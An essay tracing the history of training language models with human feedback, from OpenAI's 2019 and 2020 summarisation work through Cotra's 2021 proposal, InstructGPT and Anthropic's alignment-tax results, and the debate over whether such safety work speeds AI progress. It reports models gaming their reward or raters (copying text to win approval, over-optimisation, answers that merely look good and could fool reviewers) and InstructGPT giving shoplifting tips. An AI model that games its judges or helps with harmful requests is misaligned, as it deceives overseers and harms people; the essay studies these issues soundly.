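| Original GPT-2 model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

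Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the source's first three sentences, so it had probably not mastered summarising. They found that it had mostly learned to copy. It took 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts whole from the source, and 98% for news. It chose what to copy somewhat sensibly, for example by skipping greetings at the start of a post.

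Copying made the summaries more accurate, because a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. The model that copied was accurate in 26 of its Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for the model that imitated human summaries. But accuracy didn't explain why the workers also preferred copying to human-written summaries. The researchers thought that some workers were checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. Two researchers agreed on the best output about 60% of the time, but a researcher and a worker agreed only about 40% of the time. Chance alone would give 25%.

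An accident showed how strongly human-feedback training could push a model in the wrong direction. A coding error made one language model seek low rewards while still writing fluent text. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to produce nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The team was asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

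### Capability as a stated goal

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that using human feedback for language tasks was important "both from a capability and safety perspective". On capability, they argued that imitating human text doesn't teach a model to recover from its own mistakes, so during a long conversation it can drift into situations unlike anything in its training data. They also considered automatic scores a poor substitute for human feedback, since a model could improve its score while its writing got worse. They saw human feedback as particularly relevant to dialogue, because the goal of a conversation is hard to define without the human participant.

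The developers themselves predicted, more than three years before ChatGPT, that human feedback would improve capabilities. They named a mechanism and the kind of product that later made the method famous, dialogue systems. By "capability" they apparently meant better performance on language tasks. They didn't predict how popular dialogue systems would become, or suggest that the improvement might be dangerous. They wrote that debate and similar safety methods need communication between people and models, and described their own work as a step towards those methods.

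The paper also suggests that others could have done the same work. Ziegler and colleagues cited a separate group, led by Florian Böhm, that had trained a summarising model on human ratings at about the same time. Other researchers had used human reactions to train dialogue systems. OpenAI's team worked with larger models and more data, and it released code, some of the human choices it had collected and a smaller trained model, so any research group could then start from OpenAI's version.

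### The 2020 experiments

The team blamed the copying mainly on poor-quality data. In 2019 it had collected human choices continuously while the model trained, which made careless work hard to catch in time. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches instead. They gave the workers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Workers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

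The new models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3. The team first trained them to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts, then trained them on human feedback, using a dataset that grew to 64,832 comparisons.

People preferred summaries from the smaller model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate summaries, the figure was 43%. On this task, human feedback improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did, so a company could get better summaries from a model that was much cheaper to run. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback did better still. Its summaries were longer, which accounted for about a third of its advantage over the imitation model of the same size, but after a correction for length,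 people still preferred them to the Reddit users' own about 65% of the time.

The improvement also carried over to news articles. Without any further training, the larger model summarised them almost as well as a model of the same size that had been trained on news summaries. Developers of a general assistant need this kind of transfer because they can't collect comparisons for every possible request.

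The training still took a lot of computing and human labour. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (one specialised chip running for 320 days), and the comparisons took thousands of hours of human work. The team couldn't put the same effort into collecting high-quality example summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reward model and how much from careful human labour. A commenter on an AI safety forum similarly objected that OpenAI's discussion tended to blur the benefit of preference data with the benefit of its particular training method. The commenter also worried that the people judging the final summaries seemed to be the same ones who had supplied the training comparisons.

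Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for the reward. As they loosened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the summaries improved and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Better reward models could postpone this problem. Doubling the reward model's size raised its accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points for doubling the number of human comparisons in its training data. A developer who wanted to follow human preferences more closely therefore had a reason to build bigger models.

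### The effects that the 2020 paper named

Stiennon and colleagues wrote that their methods could apply to any task where people can compare outputs, and listed dialogue first among their examples. They also included a broader impacts statement covering harms and benefits.

| Effect | What they wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Long-term safety | The techniques are promising steps towards reducing the risks from more capable systems |
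| Existing products | Systems that now optimise crude measures, such as clicks, could serve people's well-being better |
| Misuse | Malicious users could train models to manipulate people, make them dependent or abuse them |
| Choice of values | People whom the technology affects should help to define good behaviour |
| Bias | Models trained on Reddit may write offensive or biased summaries, and need study before public use |
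| Jobs | Automating tasks that only people could do before may cause significant job losses |
| Faster AI progress | Not named |
| Investment and competition | Not named |

The entry on jobs comes closest to a forecast about capabilities. Stiennon and colleagues said they were improving the ability of machine learning to do tasks "previously only achievable by humans". They also considered large-scale job losses possible, which would require companies to adopt the technology widely, so they saw that it could have a large commercial effect. They treated this effect as a danger to workers and did not discuss what the companies might do with the money.

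The list of likely effects leaves out faster AI progress, which suggests that acceleration wasn't prominent in the team's thinking about harm, but there are other explanations. Most machine-learning researchers saw AI progress as the goal of their field and would not have expected it on a list of harms. Employees of a company trying to build very powerful AI also had little incentive to call its progress dangerous in an official publication.

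In a draft for the *Alignment Newsletter*, where he summarised new safety research, Rohin Shah welcomed the paper as a demonstration of what learning from human preferences would look like at scale. He concluded that data quality becomes very important, and that even very large models can't safely pursue a learned reward without limit. His response didn't mention acceleration either.

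## 2021: early public arguments over safety work that makes models more useful

In March 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021). Speaking for herself and not for her employer, she argued that researchers should follow OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project with similar work on many more tasks. She invited objections and answered several in advance. One was that making language models more useful might speed up AI development, an effect that OpenAI's 2020 paper did not list.

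### Health advice from GPT-3

Cotra's main example was GPT-3. It had learned from a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and she suspected that it could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. But when people asked it for advice, it imitated a random internet user. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it was, or could become, better than some large group of people at a particular task, so GPT-3 could qualify even if doctors still gave much better advice.

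Human feedback was the obvious way to draw out the model's knowledge, but it works less well when the judges lack that knowledge themselves. Someone with no medical training may prefer confident bad advice to hesitant good advice, and the reward model will learn that preference. Cotra wanted methods that would let the same person train the model to give the best advice it could.

She suggested testing these methods by "sandwiching" a model between people who know less than it does and people who know more. In one of her examples, expert software engineers train a model to solve programming puzzles, using their own solutions and feedback. The researchers then try to train an equally good model with help only from people who can't program. Suppose the engineers' model solves 80% of the puzzles, and a model that non-programmers train in the ordinary way solves 50%. If the non-programmers' model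 reaches 75% when they have assistance, the method has closed most of the gap. The assistance might come from other models that explain technical terms, or from splitting one hard judgement into small parts for different people.

Cotra excluded projects that made models larger, so training GPT-4 would not count. To count, a project probably also had to make the model "genuinely useful", and ideally the result could become a product after some design and engineering. She reasoned that if the task was neither valuable nor interesting, the researchers had probably picked a problem that was too easy.

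She therefore intended the research to affect capabilities, by making an ability already in the model available to ordinary users. She also expected this to help with safety, because better assistants could provide trustworthy forecasts, policy advice and research help before much more powerful AI arrived.

### Was this just product development?

One objection was that someone who cared only about profit would like the proposal too. Cotra agreed that the proposed research overlapped with commercial work, but she expected companies to make different choices. A company could often improve its results most cheaply by using a bigger model. It would also look for easy tasks, hire the best available judges and use shortcuts that worked for one product. Researchers following her proposal would keep the model the same size, choose hard tasks, deliberately use less expert judges and look for methods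 that worked in many fields.

These differences would separate the research from product development, but they don't limit how a company can use published results. A company that read about a successful sandwiching experiment could copy only the engineers' half, which already produces a good coding model. General methods are also easier to reuse than shortcuts designed for one product. Cotra thought a clean, general technique was rarely the most profitable option "at the current moment", so her reply depended on companies continuing to prefer specialised products. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general assistant, 20 months later.

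Another critic might have preferred work on stopping models from lying or using slurs, seeing it as more clearly related to safety and more neglected. Cotra doubted that it was more neglected, arguing that a company could avoid tasks that were hard to judge but couldn't sell an unreliable product.

### How neglected was human feedback?

One objection was that demand for useful AI might lead companies to do this work without help from safety researchers. Cotra replied that most commercial spending went to systems for one application, such as self-driving cars, or to making general models bigger. She guessed that work on human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. She thought that little of this work aimed to get models to outperform their human judges.

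She also thought it "reasonably likely" that, if Christiano hadn't led the 2020 summarisation project, nobody would have produced a human-feedback paper of similar scale and quality for another year or so. That is a guess, though she made it well before ChatGPT. She added that there seemed to be less commercial incentive to go beyond human judgement than to do the summarisation work, which implies that she already saw some commercial incentive for ordinary human feedback.

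Her reply depends on companies being slow to take up the work. She expected them to develop most of the practical know-how eventually, but thought developing it sooner and better could still be valuable, especially if powerful AI was only a few years away.

### The hundred-to-one argument

The objection about acceleration applied even if safety researchers built no larger models themselves. Their work might show that existing models were more capable than people had realised, and others might then invest heavily in scaling.

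Cotra answered with a comparison of spending. She put total spending on AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times the spending on the sort of alignment work she proposed. Write A for the total and H for the alignment work. Extra alignment spending of h speeds up AI by the same proportion as it increases alignment work only if it attracts extra AI investment, a, such that

a / A = h / H, which gives a = (A / H) · h ≈ 100h

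For example, if AI spending is $20 billion and alignment spending is $200 million, an extra $2 million increases alignment work by 1%. That $2 million would have to attract $200 million of new investment to increase AI spending by 1%. Cotra thought this unlikely, because investors were already excited and AI companies were trying hard to excite them further. Safety researchers would also partly displace people who would have done similar work for profit. Their results might move some money away from making models larger and towards making them helpful.

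The comparison assumes that growth should be measured proportionally. The project would easily pass Cotra's test even if the extra $2 million attracted $20 million of AI investment. That is reasonable if safety depends on the ratio of alignment work to AI progress, but less reassuring if alignment needs a certain number of years, because any acceleration would leave less time for it.

The calculation also counts only new investment, but a company that adopts a published method can get more out of the money it already has. OpenAI had just done this with its smaller summarisation model.

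Cotra accepted that exciting demonstrations were much more likely than written arguments to attract investment, and that this research could produce them. She said this concern made her somewhat less enthusiastic about the research, largely out of deference to people who took it more seriously. But she expected the boom in AI investment to last several more years anyway, and she wasn't fully convinced that faster AI progress would be bad overall.

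Cotra's replies on neglect and acceleration are hard to reconcile. If a human-feedback paper would have taken another year without safety researchers, they brought forward both its safety benefits and its commercial effects by a year. If companies were about to do the same work, safety researchers made little difference to either. Cotra could avoid this problem if safety researchers worked only on going beyond human judgement, the part she expected companies to neglect. But she thought models might not yet be good enough for that, and in the meantime recommended more projects like the 2020 summarisation work.

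### What MIRI objected to

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, commented on a draft of Cotra's post between 1 and 3 March, and their comments became public on 5 March. They objected that the work might not reach the hard part of alignment. They did not press the concern that it might speed up AI development, even though MIRI had made its own research secret by default partly because that research might help AI developers.

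Yudkowsky was mainly concerned that nobody knew what GPT-3 was "thinking" or how to make it use its medical knowledge instead of some other pattern it had learned. Training it from the outside might produce better answers without solving this. If AI was still this opaque when it became superhuman, he wrote, everyone would die. He had more hope for research into the model's internals.

He found sandwiching interesting but distrusted the conclusions people might draw from it. A method that helps non-experts supervise a weak model might fail with one clever enough to manipulate them, or in a world that the AI had changed. He also said that one version of the project amounted to "asking for a capability solution and praying it will be more alignable". He was doubting that the solution would help with alignment, and didn't argue that it would bring dangerous AI sooner.

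Hubinger worried that researchers would spend most of their time on engineering for particular tasks. Getting GPT-3 to give good medical advice, for example, would require a lot of work specific to medicine, and he would have preferred research on getting it to answer questions honestly. He thought the differences Cotra had drawn between her proposal and for-profit work might limit the engineering somewhat, but he wasn't sure why her approach would be better. Cotra replied that usefulness tested whether researchers had chosen a hard enough problem, and that they should skip turning the result into a product. She also thought a focus on honesty might lead people to correct only the errors they could already notice. Hubinger found this fairly persuasive but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering". He thought the practical know-how and the helpful assistants would probably come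 about by default, so they were a weaker reason for safety researchers to do the work.

In the published comments, neither researcher discussed Cotra's reply about investment in scaling. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with her whole answer on neglect, and wrote that if Open Philanthropy failed to fund a proposal as good as the 2020 summarisation work, he would contact other funders or possibly have MIRI pay for it. He was one of the field's most prominent pessimists, and in March 2021 he was publicly asking for more research of this kind, though he may have worried about acceleration without mentioning it.

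### Readers who worried about investment

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought that any project judged entirely by human feedback was doomed, because people can't reliably tell whether a complicated answer is good. Training would favour answers that looked good to people, including investors and engineers. He therefore expected the projects that did least for alignment to produce the most impressive demonstrations, which might attract investors.

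Wentworth liked sandwiching because the experts could expose answers that only looked good, provided none of their data went into the training. He gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a general way without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that a real solution would impress machine-learning researchers more than ordinary human feedback would. Wentworth partly agreed, writing that "alignment is a bottleneck to value for GPT", but he thought making something that looked impressive was much easier than solving the hard problem.

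In these comments, 20 months before ChatGPT, Wentworth publicly forecast that human feedback could attract investment. He named a mechanism and understood that GPT-3's poor alignment limited its value. He didn't predict how much investment would follow or when, and he gave no particular product as an example. He also welcomed the economic value that Cotra's approach could create, so he didn't regard all commercial benefit as harmful.

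Ben Pace selected the post for promotion on LessWrong, the forum where Cotra had published it, but said he was generally terrified of recommendations like hers. He worried that people might advance capabilities by accident, or might prove so good at building useful models that an AI company would hire them to do more of it. Cotra hoped many people could enter the field and estimated that a strong software engineer could retrain in 6 to 12 months, so trained people could plausibly move into AI companies.

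Pace also rejected the hundred-to-one argument. He believed the small community worried about AI risk had already had effects 100 times larger than its size would suggest. If so, a hundredfold effect on investment would not be so surprising. He gave no examples or calculation, so his figure is no firmer than Cotra's. He still called her proposal one of the least terrifying in the area.

Another commenter credited Justin Shovelain with the argument that alignment researchers' work might be closer to human-level AI than ordinary commercial research. Cotra doubted this. She reasoned that if her proposal were the best way to improve capabilities, companies would be making a large mistake by not already pursuing it, and she wouldn't bet on that.

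Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later recalled private arguments about the commercial effects of human feedback, but no public statement of his on the subject from 2021 has been found. Wentworth's remark about a bottleneck is the closest dated statement to the claim that human feedback removed an obstacle to selling language models, but he was talking about actually aligning GPT and doubted that human feedback alone could do so.

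A commenter at OpenAI said the proposal resembled work already being done there, largely because of Christiano's influence. Another, from the research organisation Ought, said it was "exactly" what Ought was doing as it turned GPT-3 into Elicit, a research assistant. The research programme could therefore be very close to product development, even at an organisation interested in alignment.

### Would companies have left the work undone?

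When Cotra's post appeared, Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to make this research a priority and wasn't seeking applications. By the end of October 2021 it was inviting grant proposals on four technical topics, including enhancing human feedback, so researchers who found her argument convincing could apply for money to act on it.

In November, Christiano and Yudkowsky published dialogues about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected fairly gradual progress, partly because developers and investors look hard for valuable improvements and rarely leave them undone for long. Yudkowsky thought people overlooked important ideas more often, which left more room for sudden jumps. Cotra had shared an intuition similar to Christiano's in March, when she doubted that models would jump from nearly useless to extraordinarily useful just because nobody had bothered to make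 them helpful.

The disagreement was about AI progress in general, but it has consequences for human feedback. If companies quickly find valuable methods, they would soon have used human feedback without the safety teams, so the teams' work had only a small effect on the pace of AI. If companies often miss such methods, the safety teams could have brought a major commercial improvement forward by years. Yudkowsky's view therefore gives more reason to worry about publishing useful alignment research, although he hadn't raised that worry about Cotra's proposal.

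Christiano's view also makes it harder to foresee a large effect. Someone in 2021 who saw few companies investing in human feedback couldn't easily tell whether it was worth little to them or whether they needed time to learn how to use it, since OpenAI's strongest results on language were only months old. Cotra's own estimate of a one-year delay allows for the second explanation. In a market growing as fast as AI, a year could matter commercially even if the work was soon done.

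About 20 months after Cotra's post, around the time of ChatGPT's release, a reader reviewing it on LessWrong wrote that researchers had done little work on sandwiching, while "a small cottage industry" had grown up around using human feedback to make language models do various things. The reviewer thought the idea of deliberately handicapping a model to understand it better was harder to spread.

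## Early 2022: human feedback improves a commercial product

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API, which other companies' software uses to send text to a language model and get a reply. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who led the project, announced the change in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) and wrote that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

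Customers had already been testing InstructGPT for more than a year. An early version, trained only on example answers, became available in January 2021, two months before Cotra's post. So OpenAI's alignment team was already using human feedback work to develop a product while safety researchers publicly debated whether such work was too close to product development.

### Training on customers' requests

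OpenAI's earlier language experiments had used book passages, news articles and Reddit posts, but training InstructGPT required instructions. Customers rarely typed those into GPT-3, presumably because it didn't follow them reliably. Ouyang and colleagues therefore began by asking contractors to make up tasks, some based on the uses customers had described when applying for access. Once an early InstructGPT model was live, the team could collect real requests from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where OpenAI notified customers that it might train on their text.

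The team took at most 200 requests from each customer. It tested the finished models on requests from customers it had left out of the training data. A laboratory without a product would have had to guess what people wanted from a language model.

While collecting the training data, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For most tasks in the final evaluation, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, and to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would "rather receive from a customer assistant". The training produced a model that helped with harmful requests too. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery shop, GPT-3 listed other questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical tips on stealing. The team thought following harmful instructions was perhaps their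 models' greatest limitation.

### What the contractors preferred

The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size. For the largest models, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time.

Some of this gain was available without any training. Two of the researchers competed for an hour each to find the best text to put before a request to make GPT-3 act more like an assistant. InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3 was given the winning text. In the formula for comparing two answers, those win rates correspond to reward differences of about 1.7 and 0.9, so by this rough measure two hours of work on prompts closed about half the gap. But most customers wouldn't have had a researcher to do that work.

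Contractors also preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT to those from the largest GPT-3, which had about 135 times as many parameters, even when the winning text was added to GPT-3's prompt. As with the 2020 summaries, a company could get better-liked answers from a much cheaper model.

Human feedback also made the product more reliable in some ways. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the answer should come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were told to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction. It scored no better than GPT-3 on bias.

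The team also compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate example answers. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, so the training stages after this supervised fine-tuning added a lot. As in 2020, though, the comparison can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extra human data. The published win rates also weren't measured on the exact models that customers used, which OpenAI had trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method".

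### Could public data have done the same?

FLAN and T0 are public collections of tasks phrased as instructions, which other groups had used for fine-tuning. If training on them had worked as well, any company with a large language model could have matched InstructGPT without paying contractors or building a reward model. The team tested this by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection.

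The FLAN and T0 models both beat plain GPT-3, but only did about as well as GPT-3 prompted with the winning text from the competition. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the model trained on OpenAI's own example answers, and the T0 model won 26.8%. In direct comparisons, InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues blamed the mismatch between academic tasks and customers' requests, which were mostly for open-ended writing and brainstorming. They also thought the public collections might have too little variety.

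These results suggest that InstructGPT would have been hard to match with the public data of the time. They are weaker evidence that human-feedback training itself was hard to replace. A rival could have beaten FLAN and T0 without a reward model, by training a model on answers that contractors wrote to realistic requests. The comparison also favoured OpenAI, because the test requests came from its own customers and resembled its training data.

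### Less than 2% of the computing

Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a whole day.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 itself | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

Together the two tuning runs used 64.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.8% of what the base model's original training (pretraining) used. This leaves out contractors' pay, researchers' salaries and the experiments along the way. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that even with data collection and experimental runs included, the cost was "modest relative to pretraining".

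OpenAI reasoned that the tuning could teach GPT-3 little that was new, because it used less than 2% as much computing and data as the original training. It concluded that the tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. The small size of the training run doesn't prove this, since a little of the right data can sometimes teach a lot. But one of the team's examples is consistent with it, since GPT-3 without any tuning gave an answer about half the time when asked about a piece of computer code.

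Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models", because human feedback had made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size had. In the March 2022 version, they limited this claim to the kinds of language tasks their customers had. They dropped that limit from the shorter version for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference held late that year.

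Cotra had suggested in 2021 that successful alignment work might move some money away from scaling, and a team at a leading laboratory was now recommending that shift, which could have been good news for people who worried about larger models. But although the small InstructGPT was a better assistant than the large GPT-3, it knew much less. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, it scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%. A company that wanted an assistant with more knowledge still had to train a large base model. Cheap tuning gave companies a reason to train more of these models, because it made each one more valuable.

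### The losses on standard tests

The alignment tax on the largest model varied widely between standard tests. The scores below come from tests without worked examples in the prompt. The last column gives scores for a model trained with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed into the reinforcement learning.

| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback | Human feedback with original text |
|---|---|---|---|
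| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD 2.0) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Questions that need reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Judging whether one statement follows from another (RTE) | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The mixture worked by adding a term to the usual objective, which becomes

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · E[log π(x)]

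where x is a passage of GPT-3's original training text. The last term is higher when the model still finds such passages probable, so the model pays a price for forgetting how to predict ordinary text. The team set γ to 27.8 and β to 0.02. It also tried simply raising β, but even a hundredfold increase didn't restore the lost scores in the smallest model, and it made the answers less rewarding. The mixture took about twice as long to train as reinforcement learning alone.

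It worked very unevenly. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag and recovered about two-thirds of the loss on translation, but hardly any of it on DROP. With worked examples in the prompt, however, the final model matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and came within two points of it on DROP. So the model could probably still do most of the reading tasks, but without examples it no longer answered them in the way the tests required.

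Ouyang and colleagues called these results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". They wanted a low tax for the familiar reason that any "technique with a high tax might not see adoption."

### Anthropic's alignment bonus

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees including Dario Amodei, had been studying the same problem. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (December 2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues tested a technique that required far fewer resources than human-feedback training. They gave language models a prompt that presented them as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then checked whether the models got worse at other tasks.

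The prompt made smaller models significantly worse at programming problems but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. It slightly lowered performance for models of every size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, though the wording and layout of the test mattered much more than the prompt. Askell and colleagues thought the prompt might confuse small models.

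The company's experiments with human-feedback training gave a similar result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers held open-ended conversations with a model and chose between two replies at each step. Some workers asked for help and picked the better reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn what to avoid. The team updated its models about once a week and had the workers talk to the new versions.

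Bai and colleagues then averaged the models' accuracy on seven standard tests. They found "severe" alignment taxes in smaller models, but what they called an alignment bonus in the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. These larger models scored higher than their base models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it did. The bonus therefore seems to come mainly from making the models easier to use, since a few examples give a base model the same information about what a question requires as the training did.

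Human-feedback training on ordinary conversation also improved models that Anthropic had already tuned to write Python code, presumably because they became better at following instructions in general. Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment training harms capabilities with "an almost-categorical no". Seven months before ChatGPT's release, they expected aligned models to be easier to use and deploy, and so saw "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment".

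They suggested that larger models gain more because they learn from fine-tuning more efficiently and forget less. OpenAI's results only partly fit this. The next table compares InstructGPT, trained with some of the original training text mixed in, with GPT-3 of the same size. It shows how many points InstructGPT gained or lost, again without worked examples.

| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
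|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | +0.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −4.5 |
| DROP | −3.0 | −9.3 | −12.3 |
| French-to-English translation | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.6 |

Only HellaSwag shows a bonus that grows with model size. It is also the only one of these four tests that Anthropic included in its average, so part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. The training also differed, since Anthropic used larger reward models and skipped the stage of imitating contractors' answers. Anthropic's "almost-categorical no" is fair for the tests it ran, but tests of translation and reading comprehension could have led to a different answer.

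Because the effects of human-feedback training depended on model size, Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Researchers who accepted this had a safety reason to train or gain access to larger models. Anthropic also released its helpfulness data and hoped such releases would become standard practice, which would make it cheaper for anyone to build an assistant.

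### One gain, two ways to count it

Leike later explained in detail why he wanted a low alignment tax, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The essay mentions ChatGPT, and LessWrong's *Alignment tax* page has a link to it dated 6 January 2023, so he finished it within about five weeks of ChatGPT's release. That is too late for it to count as a forecast, but his January 2022 announcement with Lowe already contained the main argument about adoption.

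Leike divided the alignment tax into three kinds: performance, development and time to deployment. The performance tax is the extra computing an aligned model needs to match an unaligned one. If the aligned model has to write two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100%. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to another company's API.

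Leike considered InstructGPT's performance tax "quite significantly negative" for most uses, because base models are hard to work with. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to a base model of similar size. He contrasted this with DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose safety restrictions had blocked some legitimate uses. Competitors with fewer restrictions spread more widely, though he noted that they also differed in other ways.

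His rough guess for the development tax was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, several times the share for computing. Most of that tax didn't depend on the model's size, so it would matter less for more expensive models. Getting to deployment had taken about nine months for GPT-3, but with its existing code and data OpenAI could now produce a fairly good model within three months.

Suppose a base model would earn a company $50 million a year, while an aligned version would earn $80 million and cost an extra $5 million. Aligning the model would gain the company $25 million. Two people could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the work was a success. Someone who wants companies to adopt alignment methods would see it as a clear success, because even a company with no interest in safety would choose the aligned model. Someone who fears faster AI progress might not, because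 the $25 million could help pay for the next, more powerful model and let the company start selling it six months sooner.

Their disagreement depended partly on how well the method would work later. Leike expected existing techniques to fail on models that could do tasks people struggle to judge. If he was right, the commercial gain would arrive years before anyone knew whether the method's successors could control such models. He also wrote that if alignment couldn't keep up with capabilities, developers would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he considered a very difficult coordination problem.

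### The harms that OpenAI discussed

In their discussion of broader impacts, Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model which follows instructions better is also easier to misuse, for example to write convincing misinformation or abuse. They urged great care when using models in areas such as medical diagnosis, credit decisions and law enforcement. They also wrote that publishing the models would make misuse harder to control, but that keeping them behind a company's API would concentrate power and reduce transparency.

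The broader impacts section of "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" doesn't mention faster AI progress or a race between companies. It also leaves out job losses, which OpenAI's 2020 summarisation paper had named as a possible harm. The researchers must have been aware of the commercial side, since a few pages earlier they had compared the return on alignment with the return on larger models. They presented the return on alignment as an argument for more alignment work.

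Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers distinguished their work from ordinary product development by its purpose. They wrote that companies often fine-tune models on human data, but only to improve performance on a specific use, whereas OpenAI wanted to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. This describes their aims accurately enough, but those aims don't change what happens to AI progress when a general-purpose model becomes much more useful.

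### Reactions outside the safety community

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), published on the day of the announcement, Leike gave an example of what had changed. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might offer explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as though continuing a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth. The example is about ease of use, since GPT-3 presumably had this information too.

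VentureBeat's report on the same launch, *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, put the safety claim in its headline. It also listed existing uses of language models, such as writing marketing material, recipes and film scripts. Scale AI, one of OpenAI's suppliers of contractors, published *OpenAI's InstructGPT* on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. The company expected that making the models less harmful would probably take more human feedback data, which it sold.

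Eric Chu, a former member of the MIT Media Lab, was more direct about capabilities. In a short note, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, he predicted that InstructGPT would be "a big deal" and wrote that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because it performed equally well with about 100 times fewer parameters. It did match the larger model on contractors' preferences, but not on tests such as HellaSwag. The note is undated, but Chu wrote that OpenAI had published InstructGPT "recently", which suggests the first half of 2022.

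Chu saw from the published results alone that a safety team had produced something valuable to people with no interest in safety. He attributed that value to greater efficiency, and he wanted researchers to find out how much of the gain came from the algorithm and how much from the human data. He expected the work to be a big deal but didn't say what kind, and he didn't mention a mass-market product or a rush of investment.

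## April and May 2022: is human-feedback training capabilities research?

Safety researchers had wanted an alignment method that companies would adopt for their own reasons, and by early 2022 OpenAI had put one into its main product. In April and May, several people debated on LessWrong whether this was good news. The discussion began with a different complaint, that human feedback rewards models for fooling people, but within ten days it had turned to whether safety researchers were doing the AI companies' work for them.

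### Training for what looks good

In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike had recently proposed building an AI system that could help find better alignment techniques, a more modest goal than solving alignment once and for all. Somebody would still have to judge the system's ideas, and Wentworth objected in the comments that this was the main problem. Rewarding proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

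Wentworth asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Being correct is a demanding condition, so he expected documents that look good and are good to be exponentially rarer than documents that merely look good. Another commenter made up some numbers to illustrate this: 2^200 texts that look promising, of which 2^100 are correct. The chance that a randomly chosen promising text is correct would then be

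2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

or about one in 10^30. Closer study would improve the odds, but perhaps not by enough. One guess in the thread was that five years of Christiano's attention might reduce the persuasive texts to 2^150, which still leaves a chance of about one in 10^15.

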